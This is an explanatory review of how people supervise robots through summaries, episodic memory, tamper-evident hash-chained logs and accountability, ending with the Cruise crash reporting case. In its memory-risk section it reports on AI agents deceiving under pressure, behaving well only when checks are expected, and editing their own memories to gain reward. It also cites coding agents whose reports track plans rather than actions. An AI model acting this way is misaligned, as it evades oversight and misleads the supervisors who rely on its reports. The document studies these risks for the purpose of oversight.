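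These newer tests score outcomes and rankings, not whole accounts, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 98% or 47.5%. They do give a rough idea of how well software could flag failures for a supervisor. If 5 of 50 episodes failed and the software correctly identified 77% of both failures and successes, it would flag about four of the five failures and about ten successful episodes. If the software shared the tendency to assume success, it would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more failures. On 30 staged household failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 12 in Navasardyan and colleagues' main test and 17 in another run with different settings.

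Different models often made different mistakes, so asking a second model is a better check than asking the first one another question. But a majority vote of the three best models scored only 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost roughly three times as much. Disagreements between models might be more useful as a sign that a person should look at the recording.

For now, a supervisor has more reason to trust a video-based account on whether the robot moved a knife to the fridge than on whether the fridge door closed properly. Force sensors and microphones could help verify that the door closed properly. Four of the 14 collections include recordings from such sensors, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only images and the instruction.

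## Whether supervisors learn more from summaries than from raw recordings

A supervisor can misread an accurate account of a robot's work, and an inaccurate account does more damage if she doesn't check it. In *What did the Robot do in my Absence?*, Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić (2024) tested summaries by asking 30 people to find out what a robot had seen and done during 40 minutes of unsupervised work, using either the raw video alone or the video with a summary.

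### Forty minutes underground

The videos came from robots exploring tunnels and other underground spaces on a search-and-rescue mission. Participants played an operator who had been away. For each video they answered six multiple-choice questions, three about objects (such as how many blue barrels there were) and three about events (such as whether the robot had knocked down a door). A "not sure" answer counted as wrong.

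Each participant did four tasks. In one they had only the raw video, which they could play at two, four or eight times normal speed. In the other three they also had a summary, which was a short video in one task, a storyboard of still images in another, and text in the third. Half the participants received generic summaries that the software had made in advance, while the other half typed queries and received a query-driven summary for each.

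For the generic summaries, a network trained on human-made video summaries scored every frame for importance. The software then chose 24 high-scoring images that differed from one another, or about six minutes of high-scoring video. For the query-driven summaries, another network turned the query and the footage into lists of numbers that are similar when words and pictures match in meaning. The software then showed four images that matched the query well, or the six eight-second clips that matched it best. A language model wrote the text summaries using only 100 frames from the short summary video, not the original footage. It wrote about six sentences for a generic summary and one sentence for each query.

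Katuwandeniya and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adds up the effects of the summary type, its form and the kind of question. A total of *x* means a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a query-driven storyboard and a question about objects, the total is −0.901 + 0.945 + 0.905 = 0.949, or a 72% chance of a correct answer. The same calculation gives the other estimates in the table. The raw video estimates come from a separate model, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little.

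| What participants had | Objects | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video only | 36% | 51% |
| Generic short video | 29% | 64% |
| Generic storyboard | 50% | 28% |
| Generic text | 14% | 33% |
| Query-driven short video | 51% | 82% |
| Query-driven storyboard | 72% | 50% |
| Query-driven text | 29% | 56% |

Query-driven summaries led to significantly more correct answers than raw video or generic summaries. Generic summaries did not significantly improve on raw video. Storyboards, which Katuwandeniya and colleagues consider the most effective form of summary, worked best only for questions about objects. For questions about events, they did about as well as text and much worse than short videos.

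The comparison between forms also has a weakness, because each form was tested in a different task with its own video and questions. If the text task happened to have harder questions, text would look worse than it is. The comparison with raw video has the same problem. The evidence that query-driven summaries work better than generic ones is stronger, because both groups saw the same videos and answered the same questions.

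Participants spent about 7.9 minutes on the task with raw video alone, and query-driven summaries added about 2.6 minutes. Some of the added time was spent waiting for the software, which took an average of 9 seconds to produce a storyboard, 16 for a video and 23 for a text. The task took about two minutes less with storyboards than with short videos, and about three minutes less with texts than with short videos.

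Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Generic summaries lowered it significantly compared with raw video, and participants suspected that the software had left things out. Query-driven summaries improved accuracy but did not significantly change confidence.

### What this means for plain language

DeChant and Bauer expect people to understand a short account in plain language quickly and accurately. In this experiment, participants understood text quickly but not accurately. They liked it least of the three forms, mainly because it gave them no evidence to check.

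The problem comes partly from how the software made the texts. A model given 100 frames of a short video can't describe what the clips left out. When participants searched for a blue barrel, the clips often showed the most prominent one and missed another. With video summaries, 16 of the 30 participants answered that there was one barrel when there were two. A text made from the same clips would probably contain the same mistake and lack the pictures. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against texts made this way than against written accounts in general.

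The answers to one of the storyboard questions even favour words over images. The generic storyboard included an image of a door that the robot had knocked down, yet 12 of the 15 people who had it answered "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the robot had knocked down a door. One correct sentence would have told them that it had, which a still image of a fallen door does not show.

Language also helped participants search the records. They typed queries in ordinary words and got the best results when the answers were pictures. This fits the part of DeChant and Bauer's proposal in which people question the robot, but not their preference for answers in words alone. However, the researchers had given participants the questions, so they knew what to search for, whereas a supervisor at home often would not.

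### When words add what the camera misses

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested sentences that gave information the pictures did not. Seventy people with no robotics expertise watched a simulated robot fail while moving objects, such as a milk carton, from a table to a counter. They all saw animated images of the actions before each failure and three views of the final scene, then had to identify the cause and suggest a solution.

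One group received no explanation. The other four received a sentence with different contents:

- **Failed action only:** the robot could not find the object.
- **With context:** the robot could not find the object because something was blocking its view.
- **With history:** the robot finished scanning the objects around it but could not find the right one.
- **With both:** the robot finished scanning but could not find the object because something was blocking its view.

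Das and colleagues measured how much each group improved over an earlier round in which it saw no explanations. Sentences with context helped people identify causes significantly more than sentences without it. Sentences with history did better than no explanation, but the reported comparisons do not show that they did better than sentences without history. The history included only the last action the robot had completed, so the experiment provides little evidence about accounts of a whole day.

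The most detailed sentences helped especially with faults in the robot's hardware or software, which the images did not show. This may partly explain why the results differed from those of the underground experiment, where the text came entirely from the video.

Das and colleagues then trained a model to write the fullest kind of sentence and tested it on 41 people. Its explanations helped about as much as handwritten ones, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

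People can also learn from seeing a robot's decisions as it makes them. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, used a small robot that roams looking for humans. A screen showed its six main priorities, such as avoiding an obstacle or confirming that it had found a person, and highlighted whichever was active. Forty-five people watched a video of the robot online and 55 watched it directly at a science centre in Bristol, but only some of them saw the screen. A researcher who did not know who had seen it marked their descriptions of the robot's behaviour out of six. The screen raised the average mark from 1.86 to 3.39 online and from 1.89 to 3.52 at the science centre.

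Many people still misunderstood the robot. One person with a scientific or technical degree thought it was making a 3D map and might throw something into a bucket. At the science centre, the share of people who felt they understood what the robot was trying to do rose from 50% to 89%, but descriptions still scored less than 60% on average.

Initial experiments by Wortham and Rogers in *The Muttering Robot* suggest that a robot speaking its decisions aloud may improve understanding about as much as a screen does. Ngo (2024) compared ways for a robot to explain failures in person, and people preferred speech to head movements, arm movements and projected images. These results support the use of language, but the listeners could see the robot while it spoke. A supervisor who reads the same words later cannot match them to the robot's movements.

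A replay could show what a robot did together with what it was trying to do. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (2022) describes a system in which a robot repeats an earlier arm movement while a projector marks the object it was trying to grasp. In one example, this reveals that the robot had mistaken a torn wood chip for part of a gearbox.

### When a convincing account replaces the check

Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, put the decision display on a phone and tested it with 45 people. Those who used it were significantly more likely to say they would trust such a robot at home. That trust is a benefit only if the robot deserves it. A supervisor could similarly trust a fluent summary and not check the recording when the summary is wrong.

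In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when a robot contradicts them. In an online experiment, 176 people watched a video in which a home health robot tells its user to take medication at 4 p.m., while the user remembers 5 p.m. Some versions of the robot only stated the time. Others also explained the time with system records showing that someone had changed the schedule from an iPad on a shared family account.

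Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot. The records had no significant effect on that choice, but they changed what people thought had happened. The share who believed that the user had made a mistake was 50% without the records and 22% with them, while the share who believed that someone else had altered the information rose from 5% to 35%. People could therefore suspect that the robot's information was wrong and still act on it. However, they were imagining the decision and might have been more careful with real medication.

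Studies of software agents provide closer evidence about checking finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

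The researchers then designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Each study had 12 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but the results show why a supervisor's satisfaction is a poor measure of a summary.

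Access to the full work does not guarantee a careful check either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that were easy to miss. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect.

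A reader also cannot count on a bad session producing a noticeably less complete report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which agents wrote code for developers. The agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven, and the share did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction. The more an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions.

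*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people must assess agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors. But a recording also preserves the process, so a supervisor who reviews that process later can catch more errors than one who reviews only the output.

Designers could encourage supervisors to check summaries rather than simply trust them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and recommends making them answer a question such as why the recommendation might be wrong. Showing evidence beside each sentence could also help. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that robots repaired trust better after an error when they offered evidence, such as a photo of the workspace. But evidence alone may not be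 enough. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three designs, people found the most errors with the one organised around the task's requirements, while citations gave middling results. A household robot's report could list conditions such as "no knives left within reach" and show an image of the final scene beside each.

### Weeks of use, rare errors and several robots

Participants in these experiments used a summary or display for minutes or hours, whereas a supervisor would read summaries for months, most of them describing uneventful work. Suppose she reads 50 a day and one in 1,000 omits something serious. She would receive one such summary every 20 working days on average. If she opened five of each day's 50 recordings at random, she would have a 10% chance of opening the one that showed what the summary omitted. She would therefore need 200 working days on average to find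 her first serious omission, and she might stop opening recordings before then.

Experience could also make a supervisor too suspicious of summaries. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* reports that people became less willing to give a robot more work after as few as two errors. A supervisor who had caught two false summaries might go back to watching video, even if the summaries were still more useful on average. An experiment would have to run for weeks, with a few serious omissions planted among accurate reports, to show whether supervisors become too trusting or too suspicious.

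The underground videos came from a team of robots, but participants reviewed one recording at a time. With query-driven summaries, they needed about 10.5 minutes for every 40 minutes of video. At that rate, a supervisor would need about 21 hours to review one day's recordings from ten robots that each worked eight hours. She would have to choose which robots to ask about, and none of these experiments tested whether summaries help people make that choice.

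## What to keep, what to delete and who controls the record

A supervisor can get answers only from what the robot kept. At HERB's typical rate of 48 gigabytes per eight-hour day, four weeks of daily work would produce about 1.3 terabytes of raw logs, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. A company with 10,000 such robots would need another 480 terabytes of storage every day.

Finding anything in the logs is harder. In *Learning to Live*, a software agent working from one day of robot video took an average of 16 minutes to answer a question. The researchers' own system, which used notes and images selected beforehand, took 81 seconds. DeChant and Bauer call storing everything the simplest choice, "though perhaps not the best". A robot that works for weeks needs a smaller store it can search quickly, even if a full log exists elsewhere.

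Software has to select what goes into that store before anyone knows what the supervisor will ask. If she finds no record of the robot putting a knife in the fridge, it may never have done so, may have failed to record it, or may have deleted the record. She can tell these cases apart only if deletions are logged.

### A memory that learns what to forget

*Learning to Forget* describes H²-EMV, a memory system for ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. It works as follows:

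1. The robot takes a snapshot of what it senses and does when, for example, an action starts or ends, someone speaks, or it recognises a face.
2. Software groups snapshots into events, and events into goals such as bringing someone a cup. A language model groups the goals into broader summaries, which form the upper branches of a tree. It does this while the robot works, and may rewrite an earlier summary when a new event changes its meaning.
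3. Every item in the tree gets an expiry date. A snapshot might last 15 minutes and a goal one day, while broader summaries last longer.
4. When an item expires, a language model compares it with a list of relevance rules in plain English and gives it a score. The new expiry date is the old one plus the score times the item's default lifetime. If that date has also passed, the software deletes the item.
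5. A placeholder keeps the deleted item's time span and the first line of its summary. The software that answers questions can see that something is missing, but cannot read that line.
6. If a user complains that the robot has forgotten something important, a language model adds, merges or removes rules.

In one test, the rules required the robot to remember the exact time it saw valuable items such as keys, and which arm it used to unload the dishwasher.

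The researchers tested H²-EMV on 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, which they joined into longer histories with invented dates. They asked about an event after its details had expired, told the system to always remember such things, and later asked about a similar event. The table compares H²-EMV with a version that builds its tree the same way but never deletes anything. Tokens are fragments of text, and their number is a rough measure of the computing used.

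| | ARMAR-7, with forgetting | ARMAR-7, no forgetting | Short simulations, with forgetting | Short simulations, no forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question fully correct | 12% | 36% | 20% | 48% |
| Later question fully correct | 20% | 22% | 34% | 28% |
| Later question at least partly correct | 48% | 36% | 48% | 46% |
| Goals and broader summaries in the final tree | 232 | 460 | 52 | 132 |
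| Tokens to answer a question | 13,900 | 9,700 | 9,400 | 9,100 |

The researchers say first answers were roughly half as good with forgetting as without it. On the real recordings, the share of fully correct first answers was a third as high. Feedback closed most of the gap, partly because the version without forgetting got worse as it had more to search. Each figure for ARMAR-7 is based on 50 questions, so 20% and 22% differ by one answer.

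*Learning to Forget* also reports that H²-EMV uses 45% less memory and 35% less computing per question than an older design that keeps everything and builds its tree only when someone asks a question. Those figures match the short simulations. On the ARMAR-7 recordings, it used 11% less memory and 25% less computing than the older design. Compared with the version in the table, H²-EMV used half the memory but 43% more computing to answer. Deciding what to forget took another 3.35 million tokens, although the robot can do that work at night.

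A much simpler design, which put every goal in one long list and deleted nothing, did best in the simulations. In histories of 25 episodes, it answered 70% of first questions and 72% of later ones correctly, compared with 14% and 20% for H²-EMV. The simpler design needed 37,000 tokens per question instead of 10,200, and that number would grow with the list. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that accuracy also eventually falls when the history becomes too long for the language model. A supervisor who asks only a few questions might still prefer the longer list.

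### A rule about keys and a knife in the fridge

Suppose a householder often loses her keys and rarely asks her robot about anything else. The robot has learned to remember keys, wallets and medicine. At 16:00 on Monday it puts a knife in the fridge, and at 16:05 it finishes the job of chilling a slice of apple and throwing it away. With the lifetimes above, the snapshot of the knife expires at 16:15 that day, and the summary of the job expires at 16:05 on Tuesday.

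At 02:00 on Tuesday, the software checks for expired items. No rule mentions knives, and the language model has instructions to forget anything that no rule protects, so it will probably give the snapshot a score of 0 and delete it. Even a score of 10 would have kept the snapshot only until 18:45 on Monday, because each point adds 15 minutes. It would have needed a score of at least 39 to remain after the check. The following night, the software also deletes the summary of the job.

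On Thursday, a visitor reaches into the fridge and cuts her hand. An investigator wants to know who put the knife there, when, and which way the blade was pointing. A summary of Monday may still exist, but a line such as "prepared food and tidied the kitchen" would not help. An ethical black box may have overwritten Monday's records by then, since it replaces its oldest records once it is full.

The householder can now tell the robot to always remember where it puts knives, which will help after the next accident. But investigators are nearly always asking for the first time, and H²-EMV did worst on first questions.

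This householder meant no harm, but another might deliberately teach a robot to forget something. Because the rules are in plain English, a supervisor can at least read and correct them. The researchers warn that the language model may also delete a rule by accident, and that several users may disagree about what is relevant. Someone other than the user could set a minimum period during which the robot must keep everything, regardless of the rules.

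### Keeping the images behind the notes

The robot maker AgiBot designed LIFE, the system in *Learning to Live*, so that people can reinterpret old observations. A small model looks at one video frame per second and estimates whether a new event has occurred. It starts passing frames to a larger model when its score reaches 0.5 and stops when the score falls below 0.3. The larger model writes descriptions, which LIFE stores with their supporting images.

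People can use those images to answer questthat nobody expected. If the original notes leave out room numbers, a program can read them from the doors in the saved images and add them. After the accident with the knife, an investigator could have a program search old images for the knife, but it would find the knife only if at least one saved image showed it.

In the test with 24 hours of video from an office robot, LIFE answered six questions three times each and scored 29.5 out of 30 points. A general-purpose software agent scored 24 with the recording and 28.5 when it also had LIFE's notes and images. One question was about who owned two cups on a meeting-room table. In the example the researchers describe, LIFE went back to earlier images and found that someone had brought the green cup to the meeting. The black cup was there before anyone arrived, so LIFE did not name an owner for it.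 LIFE could not have made this distinction from a written note that two cups were on the table.

The test used six questions about one day in one office, so it is closer to a demonstration than a measurement. The software also built the memory afterwards from recorded video, so the test did not show whether the software could keep up with a working robot. The researchers say it remains an open question whether the parts of LIFE can work together reliably over long periods.

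A larger test used 618 questions about 171 long videos of everyday activities. The software had to choose which frames to describe before it knew the questions, and each method could choose the same number. The same language model then answered from the notes:

| How the software chose frames | Notes only | Notes and up to ten old images |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| LIFE's event detector | 60.5% | 63.1% |

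Better selection helped more than access to old images, and the images helped most when the selection was poor. Even the better method got more than a third of the questions wrong.

LIFE also deletes images. For each view of a place, it keeps the earliest image, the latest one and a limited number of representative ones. It also keeps any image that an event or task refers to, and the rest can be deleted. If the event detector missed the moment when the robot put the knife away, no event would refer to that image, and LIFE might delete it. LIFE therefore gives an investigator a better chance of finding the image than H²-EMV does, but doesn't guarantee that it was kept.

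### Memory as a risk

DeChant argues that episodic memory could make AI agents easier to supervise but also more dangerous. An agent can deny everything without any memory, but to keep up a false story for weeks it has to remember both what it did and what it told people. He cites an experiment in which researchers pressured the language model GPT-4 to act illegally in a simulation. The model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. DeChant treats the scratchpad as a crude form of memory, but it also let the model plan, so the result is weak evidence about memory.

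Memory could also help an agent learn when safety checks usually happen and behave well only at those times. Memory could cause accidents even without deception. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbour. Later, when the robot has to bake cookies, it enters the neighbour's apartment without asking, because it never understood that the owner had permission.

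His fourth concern is that an agent may retain things its user wants it to forget, and pass them on. He proposes four principles to contain these risks:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories accurately.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The format should let users isolate memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit its own memories.

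The last principle protects accuracy. If training rewarded a robot for the success it reported from memory, the robot might get more reward by changing the memory than by doing the work. H²-EMV fits this principle poorly because its language models rewrite summaries and select what to delete. LIFE fits it better because programs can add notes without changing the images, but its nightly clean-up can still remove images.

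DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users change memories easily and preventing the agent from doing so. A delete command that works for the householder might also work for a robot that has her password. Even if the robot behaves perfectly, the householder could order it to do something dangerous and then delete the evidence of her order.

Two separate stores would reduce both problems. The householder could control a working memory that the robot uses for its tasks. The robot could add entries to a supervisor's log, but could not read, change or delete old ones. DeChant notes that an agent's own history is easier to keep from it than public facts, which it can find on the internet. A robot that could not read the log would find it harder to invent a story that matched the entries. However, it also could not use the log to improve its work or to answer questions.

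### Other people in the house

A robot's camera also records people who never agreed to be recorded. DeChant distinguishes three kinds of intrusion. One member of a household might use the robot's memory to spy on another, a company might collect commercially valuable information about its customers, and a government might demand or secretly obtain the memories.

Demonstrations show how little work it would take to monitor people through a robot's records. During the trial of H²-EMV on ARMAR-7, a user told the robot that it should have remembered whom it met. The robot later gave a person's first name, the room and the date. A jealous partner could teach a household robot the same rule in one sentence. LIFE's test questions included who arrived first at the workstations, whether anyone visited the office after 02:00, and when the lunch break ended. An employer could use the answers to monitor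 staff.

A supervisor's log could leave out much of what the robot records. It might store the motor data and close-up images of whatever the gripper touched, and blur faces elsewhere. But if the robot injured someone outside the close-up, the log might not show who was hurt or where they stood.

Storing summaries instead of recordings offers some protection. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted made-up secret codes in chat histories and tried to make language models reveal them. When the memory held only key facts instead of the full text, the attacks' average success rate against one model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 73% to 29%. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 57% to 52%.

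However, the summaries made deletion harder. In a smaller test with 50 chat histories, Chen and colleagues deleted a code from the raw text but left the summary alone. The model still revealed the code in 21% of cases, the same rate as when they deleted nothing. It never revealed the code when they rewrote the summary from the cleaned text, removed the code from the summary, or replaced the code with a marker. The test counted only exact copies of a code, so it could not detect a private fact expressed in other words.

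Real requests are harder to carry out because users do not specify the exact text to remove. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave memory systems for chat assistants 135 requests in ordinary language. The requests were to forget single facts, whole categories or periods, or conclusions that could be drawn from other facts. No system handled more than two requests (1.5%) correctly from start to finish, and most handled none. They either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked.

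Neither test involved robots, whose images and sensor readings add more copies of the same information to find. Suppose a householder says, "Forget that my sister was here on Tuesday." The robot would have to find the images, their descriptions, the summary of the day and perhaps a rule about remembering her sister's visits. It would also have to leave the rest of Tuesday's record intact, and someone might still infer the visit from a second cup on the table.

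### Detecting changes with chained hashes

A hacked robot could alter its log to hide what it did, and a manufacturer could quietly change an entry after an accident. Tamper-evident logging lets other people detect such changes, though it does not prevent them.

The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a different text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on that entry and the previous code.

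In a toy version of this, each letter has a value from a = 1 to z = 26, and an entry's total is the sum of its letters. To get the entry's code, we multiply the previous code by 3, add the entry's total and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code. The last column shows the recalculated codes if someone changes "fridge" to "drawer".

| Entry | Letter total | Original code | Code after the change |
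|---|---|---|---|
| pick up knife | 121 | 0 × 3 + 121 = 121 | 121 |
| put knife in fridge | 174 | 121 × 3 + 174 = 537 | 121 × 3 + 194 = 557 |
| pick up apple | 126 | 537 × 3 + 126 = 1,737, so 737 | 557 × 3 + 126 = 1,797, so 797 |

If the attacker changes the word but not the codes, anyone who recalculates the second code will get 557 instead of 537. If he corrects only the second code, the third no longer matches. He can recalculate the whole chain, but it will then end in 797. A supervisor who saved the original final code, 737, somewhere else will notice the difference.

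That outside copy is essential, and the checksums in the draft standard for the ethical black box lack this protection. The robot also has to send out its latest code often. If it sends one only once an hour, an attacker could remove or rewrite up to an hour of recent entries without causing a mismatch with any saved code.

A chain can also allow deletion. In the toy version, the householder could erase the words "put knife in fridge" and leave the total of 174. All the codes would still match, and a supervisor would see that someone had deleted an entry. A real system would keep the entry's hash instead of a letter total. It should also mix a random number into each entry before hashing it, and erase that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could work out a short deleted entry by guessing its text and checking each guess against the hash.

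No chain can show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it. If the vision software mistook the knife for a spoon, the chain would protect the false entry "put spoon in fridge" as securely as a true one. A hacker who controlled the robot on Monday afternoon could make it write a false entry, and every code would still match. The chain also cannot reveal an action that the robot never logged. Only outside evidence, such as a sensor on the fridge door, could expose such errors.

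Several people can hold copies of the latest code, since it discloses almost nothing about the home. If the manufacturer, the householder and an insurer each had one, none of them could secretly rewrite the log alone. Access to the log itself is harder to share, because the injured visitor may want images that the householder wants to erase. One compromise would be to delete everything after a short period unless someone reports an injury, which would block deletion from then on. In the knife case, that period would have to be at least three days, from Monday to Thursday, unless the law required a longer one.

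## How records help to hold people responsible

Suppose the records in the knife case survive and show that the robot put the knife in the fridge at 16:00 on Monday. The visitor who cut her hand on Thursday wants someone to answer for it. Winfield and Jirotka, in *The case for an ethical black box*, call the recorder "an essential part of establishing accountability", but a record alone doesn't ensure that anyone will answer for what it shows.

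### Who answers, and to whom

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, an auditor or a superior, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about European officials, but the definition also fits a company that sells robots.

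| Step | What has to happen | What a narrative log adds in the knife case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The actor tells the forum what it did and why | When the robot moved the knife, and what it did before and after |
| Questioning | The forum tests whether the account is adequate and the conduct legitimate | Leads, such as the missing step in which the robot takes the knife out again |
| Judgement | The forum approves or condemns the conduct | Facts, but no standard for judging them |
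| Consequences | The actor may face a fine, a lawsuit, bad publicity or a reward | Nothing |

A narrative log helps most with the first two steps, but even there it provides only part of what the forum needs. The log describes what the robot did, while the manufacturer has to explain what the company did, including whether it ever tested the robot with knives. The evidence for that is in the company's test reports and emails.

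Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A manufacturer that published all its robots' logs would be transparent, but no particular forum would have to examine them. Accountability also requires the actor to be obliged to explain its conduct, because someone free to give any account can choose a flattering one. Winfield and colleagues noted in 2020 that after a robot accident at home, the family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong.

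Safety investigators leave out the last two steps because they aim to learn, not to blame. In aviation, nobody may use the information from a major safety investigation to pursue a legal claim. The visitor's lawyer, however, wants a record that she can use in court. If the same log serves both purposes, a manufacturer that fears lawsuits has a reason to record less.

### The responsibility gap

For some machines, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. The operator of an ordinary machine meets these conditions because they can learn from the manual what to expect. If a candle burns a house down during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is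 responsible.

A machine that keeps learning after it is sold can change the rules it acts on. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop to save its battery and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the child's parents had no reason to expect it. Inspecting the dog beforehand might not have helped, because a neural network does not store what it has learned as a list someone could read. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap, and thinks traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge it.

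Suppose the dog had kept a narrative log. If it galloped for the first time on the day of the accident, the log would explain the injury but would not show that anyone could have foreseen it, so the gap would remain. If it had galloped every day for three weeks, a manufacturer who received the log could have known about the danger and limited the dog's speed. Records can therefore narrow the gap for repeated behaviour if they reach someone who can change the robot.

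Whether a person is responsible for harm a robot causes depends largely on how precisely they have to foresee it. Matthias requires control over the machine's specific behaviour, but he allows that the maker of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He also says that errors are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. A critic can use this point against him by arguing that a company that lets a robot dog experiment with its gait around children knows some experiments will go wrong, even if it can't predict which. On that view, the company is responsible for deciding to sell the dog without a speed limit, and its design documents are better evidence of that decision than the dog's log.

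Records can also direct blame at the wrong person. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they could not fully control. A supervisor who receives four hundred summaries a day could end up in this position. After an accident, the manufacturer could point out that she had been sent the relevant summary, although she had no time to read it and could not change the robot's software.

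### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A crash in October 2023 tested all of Bovens's steps. It involved a driverless taxi that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running in San Francisco. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car, then filed the results with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

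At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise taxi in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided that collision either.

The taxi stopped less than two seconds later, with the woman underneath. Within a tenth of a second it moved off again, reaching 7.7 miles per hour and dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would have checked before driving on.

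Exponent traced the second movement to a wrong classification. Just before the impact, the woman was mostly hidden from the taxi's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but for a side collision it tried to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but an error in its digital map kept the software from detecting this. The taxi stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others.

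A narrative log based on the software's conclusions might have read: "There was a collision on the side of the car. The car pulled over and stopped." As in the Tempe crash, the camera images contradicted the software's label. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the taxi stopped.

### Two reports without the dragging

A silent 45-second video from nine cameras on the taxi was ready at 2:14 a.m. on 3 October, but Cruise's system did not notify employees until 6:28, after it had processed the rest of the car's data. The company's director of systems integrity had already told colleagues at 3:45, based on other data, that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials.

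One of those meetings was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. It requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. This is what Cruise gave the agency over the next month:

| Date in 2023 | What Cruise provided | The dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | A spoken summary and part of the video | Not mentioned or shown |
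| 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | The full video | Visible in one of the nine views |
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | A written report, due within one day | Omitted |
| 10 or 11 October | A second report, due after ten days | Omitted |
| 3 November | An updated report | Included |

At the morning meeting, Cruise's employees planned to show the full video and let it "speak for itself". The internet connection was poor, and, according to Quinn Emanuel, the employee showing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never restarted it. Nobody described the part the officials had missed.

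NHTSA's form asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the first report to a paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. One of the two people who had to approve his draft had discussed the dragging with colleagues that morning. Reviewers made edits, such as changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Some employees later said they had understood the form to cover only the collision.

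The second report repeated the omission because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no", and later explained that he had meant only that there was no news of her condition. The paralegal checked the company's incident database, saw nothing new and reported no updates. No lawyer appears to have reviewed that report before the paralegal sent it.

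The crash shows that a written account can mislead by omission even when the recording is intact. A supervisor who read only the first report would have learned that a Nissan hit the woman first, but not that the taxi dragged her. A hash chain would not have detected the omission, because nobody had to alter the video.

The recording eventually corrected the story because NHTSA had its own copy and somebody there watched it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), a settlement with Cruise, confirms that the agency had the complete video before Cruise submitted the first report. An official told Cruise on 13 October that NHTSA had learned of the dragging from that video. Three days later, the agency opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

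But the video also gave Cruise's employees a reason not to explain the crash in words. They assumed officials would notice the dragging and ask about it. One sentence, "The car then dragged her 20 feet", would have prevented the misunderstanding even on a bad connection. The case supports both DeChant and Bauer's preference for plain language and Winfield and Jirotka's demand for complete recordings. A sentence that cited the exact seconds and camera view would have been easy to understand and check.

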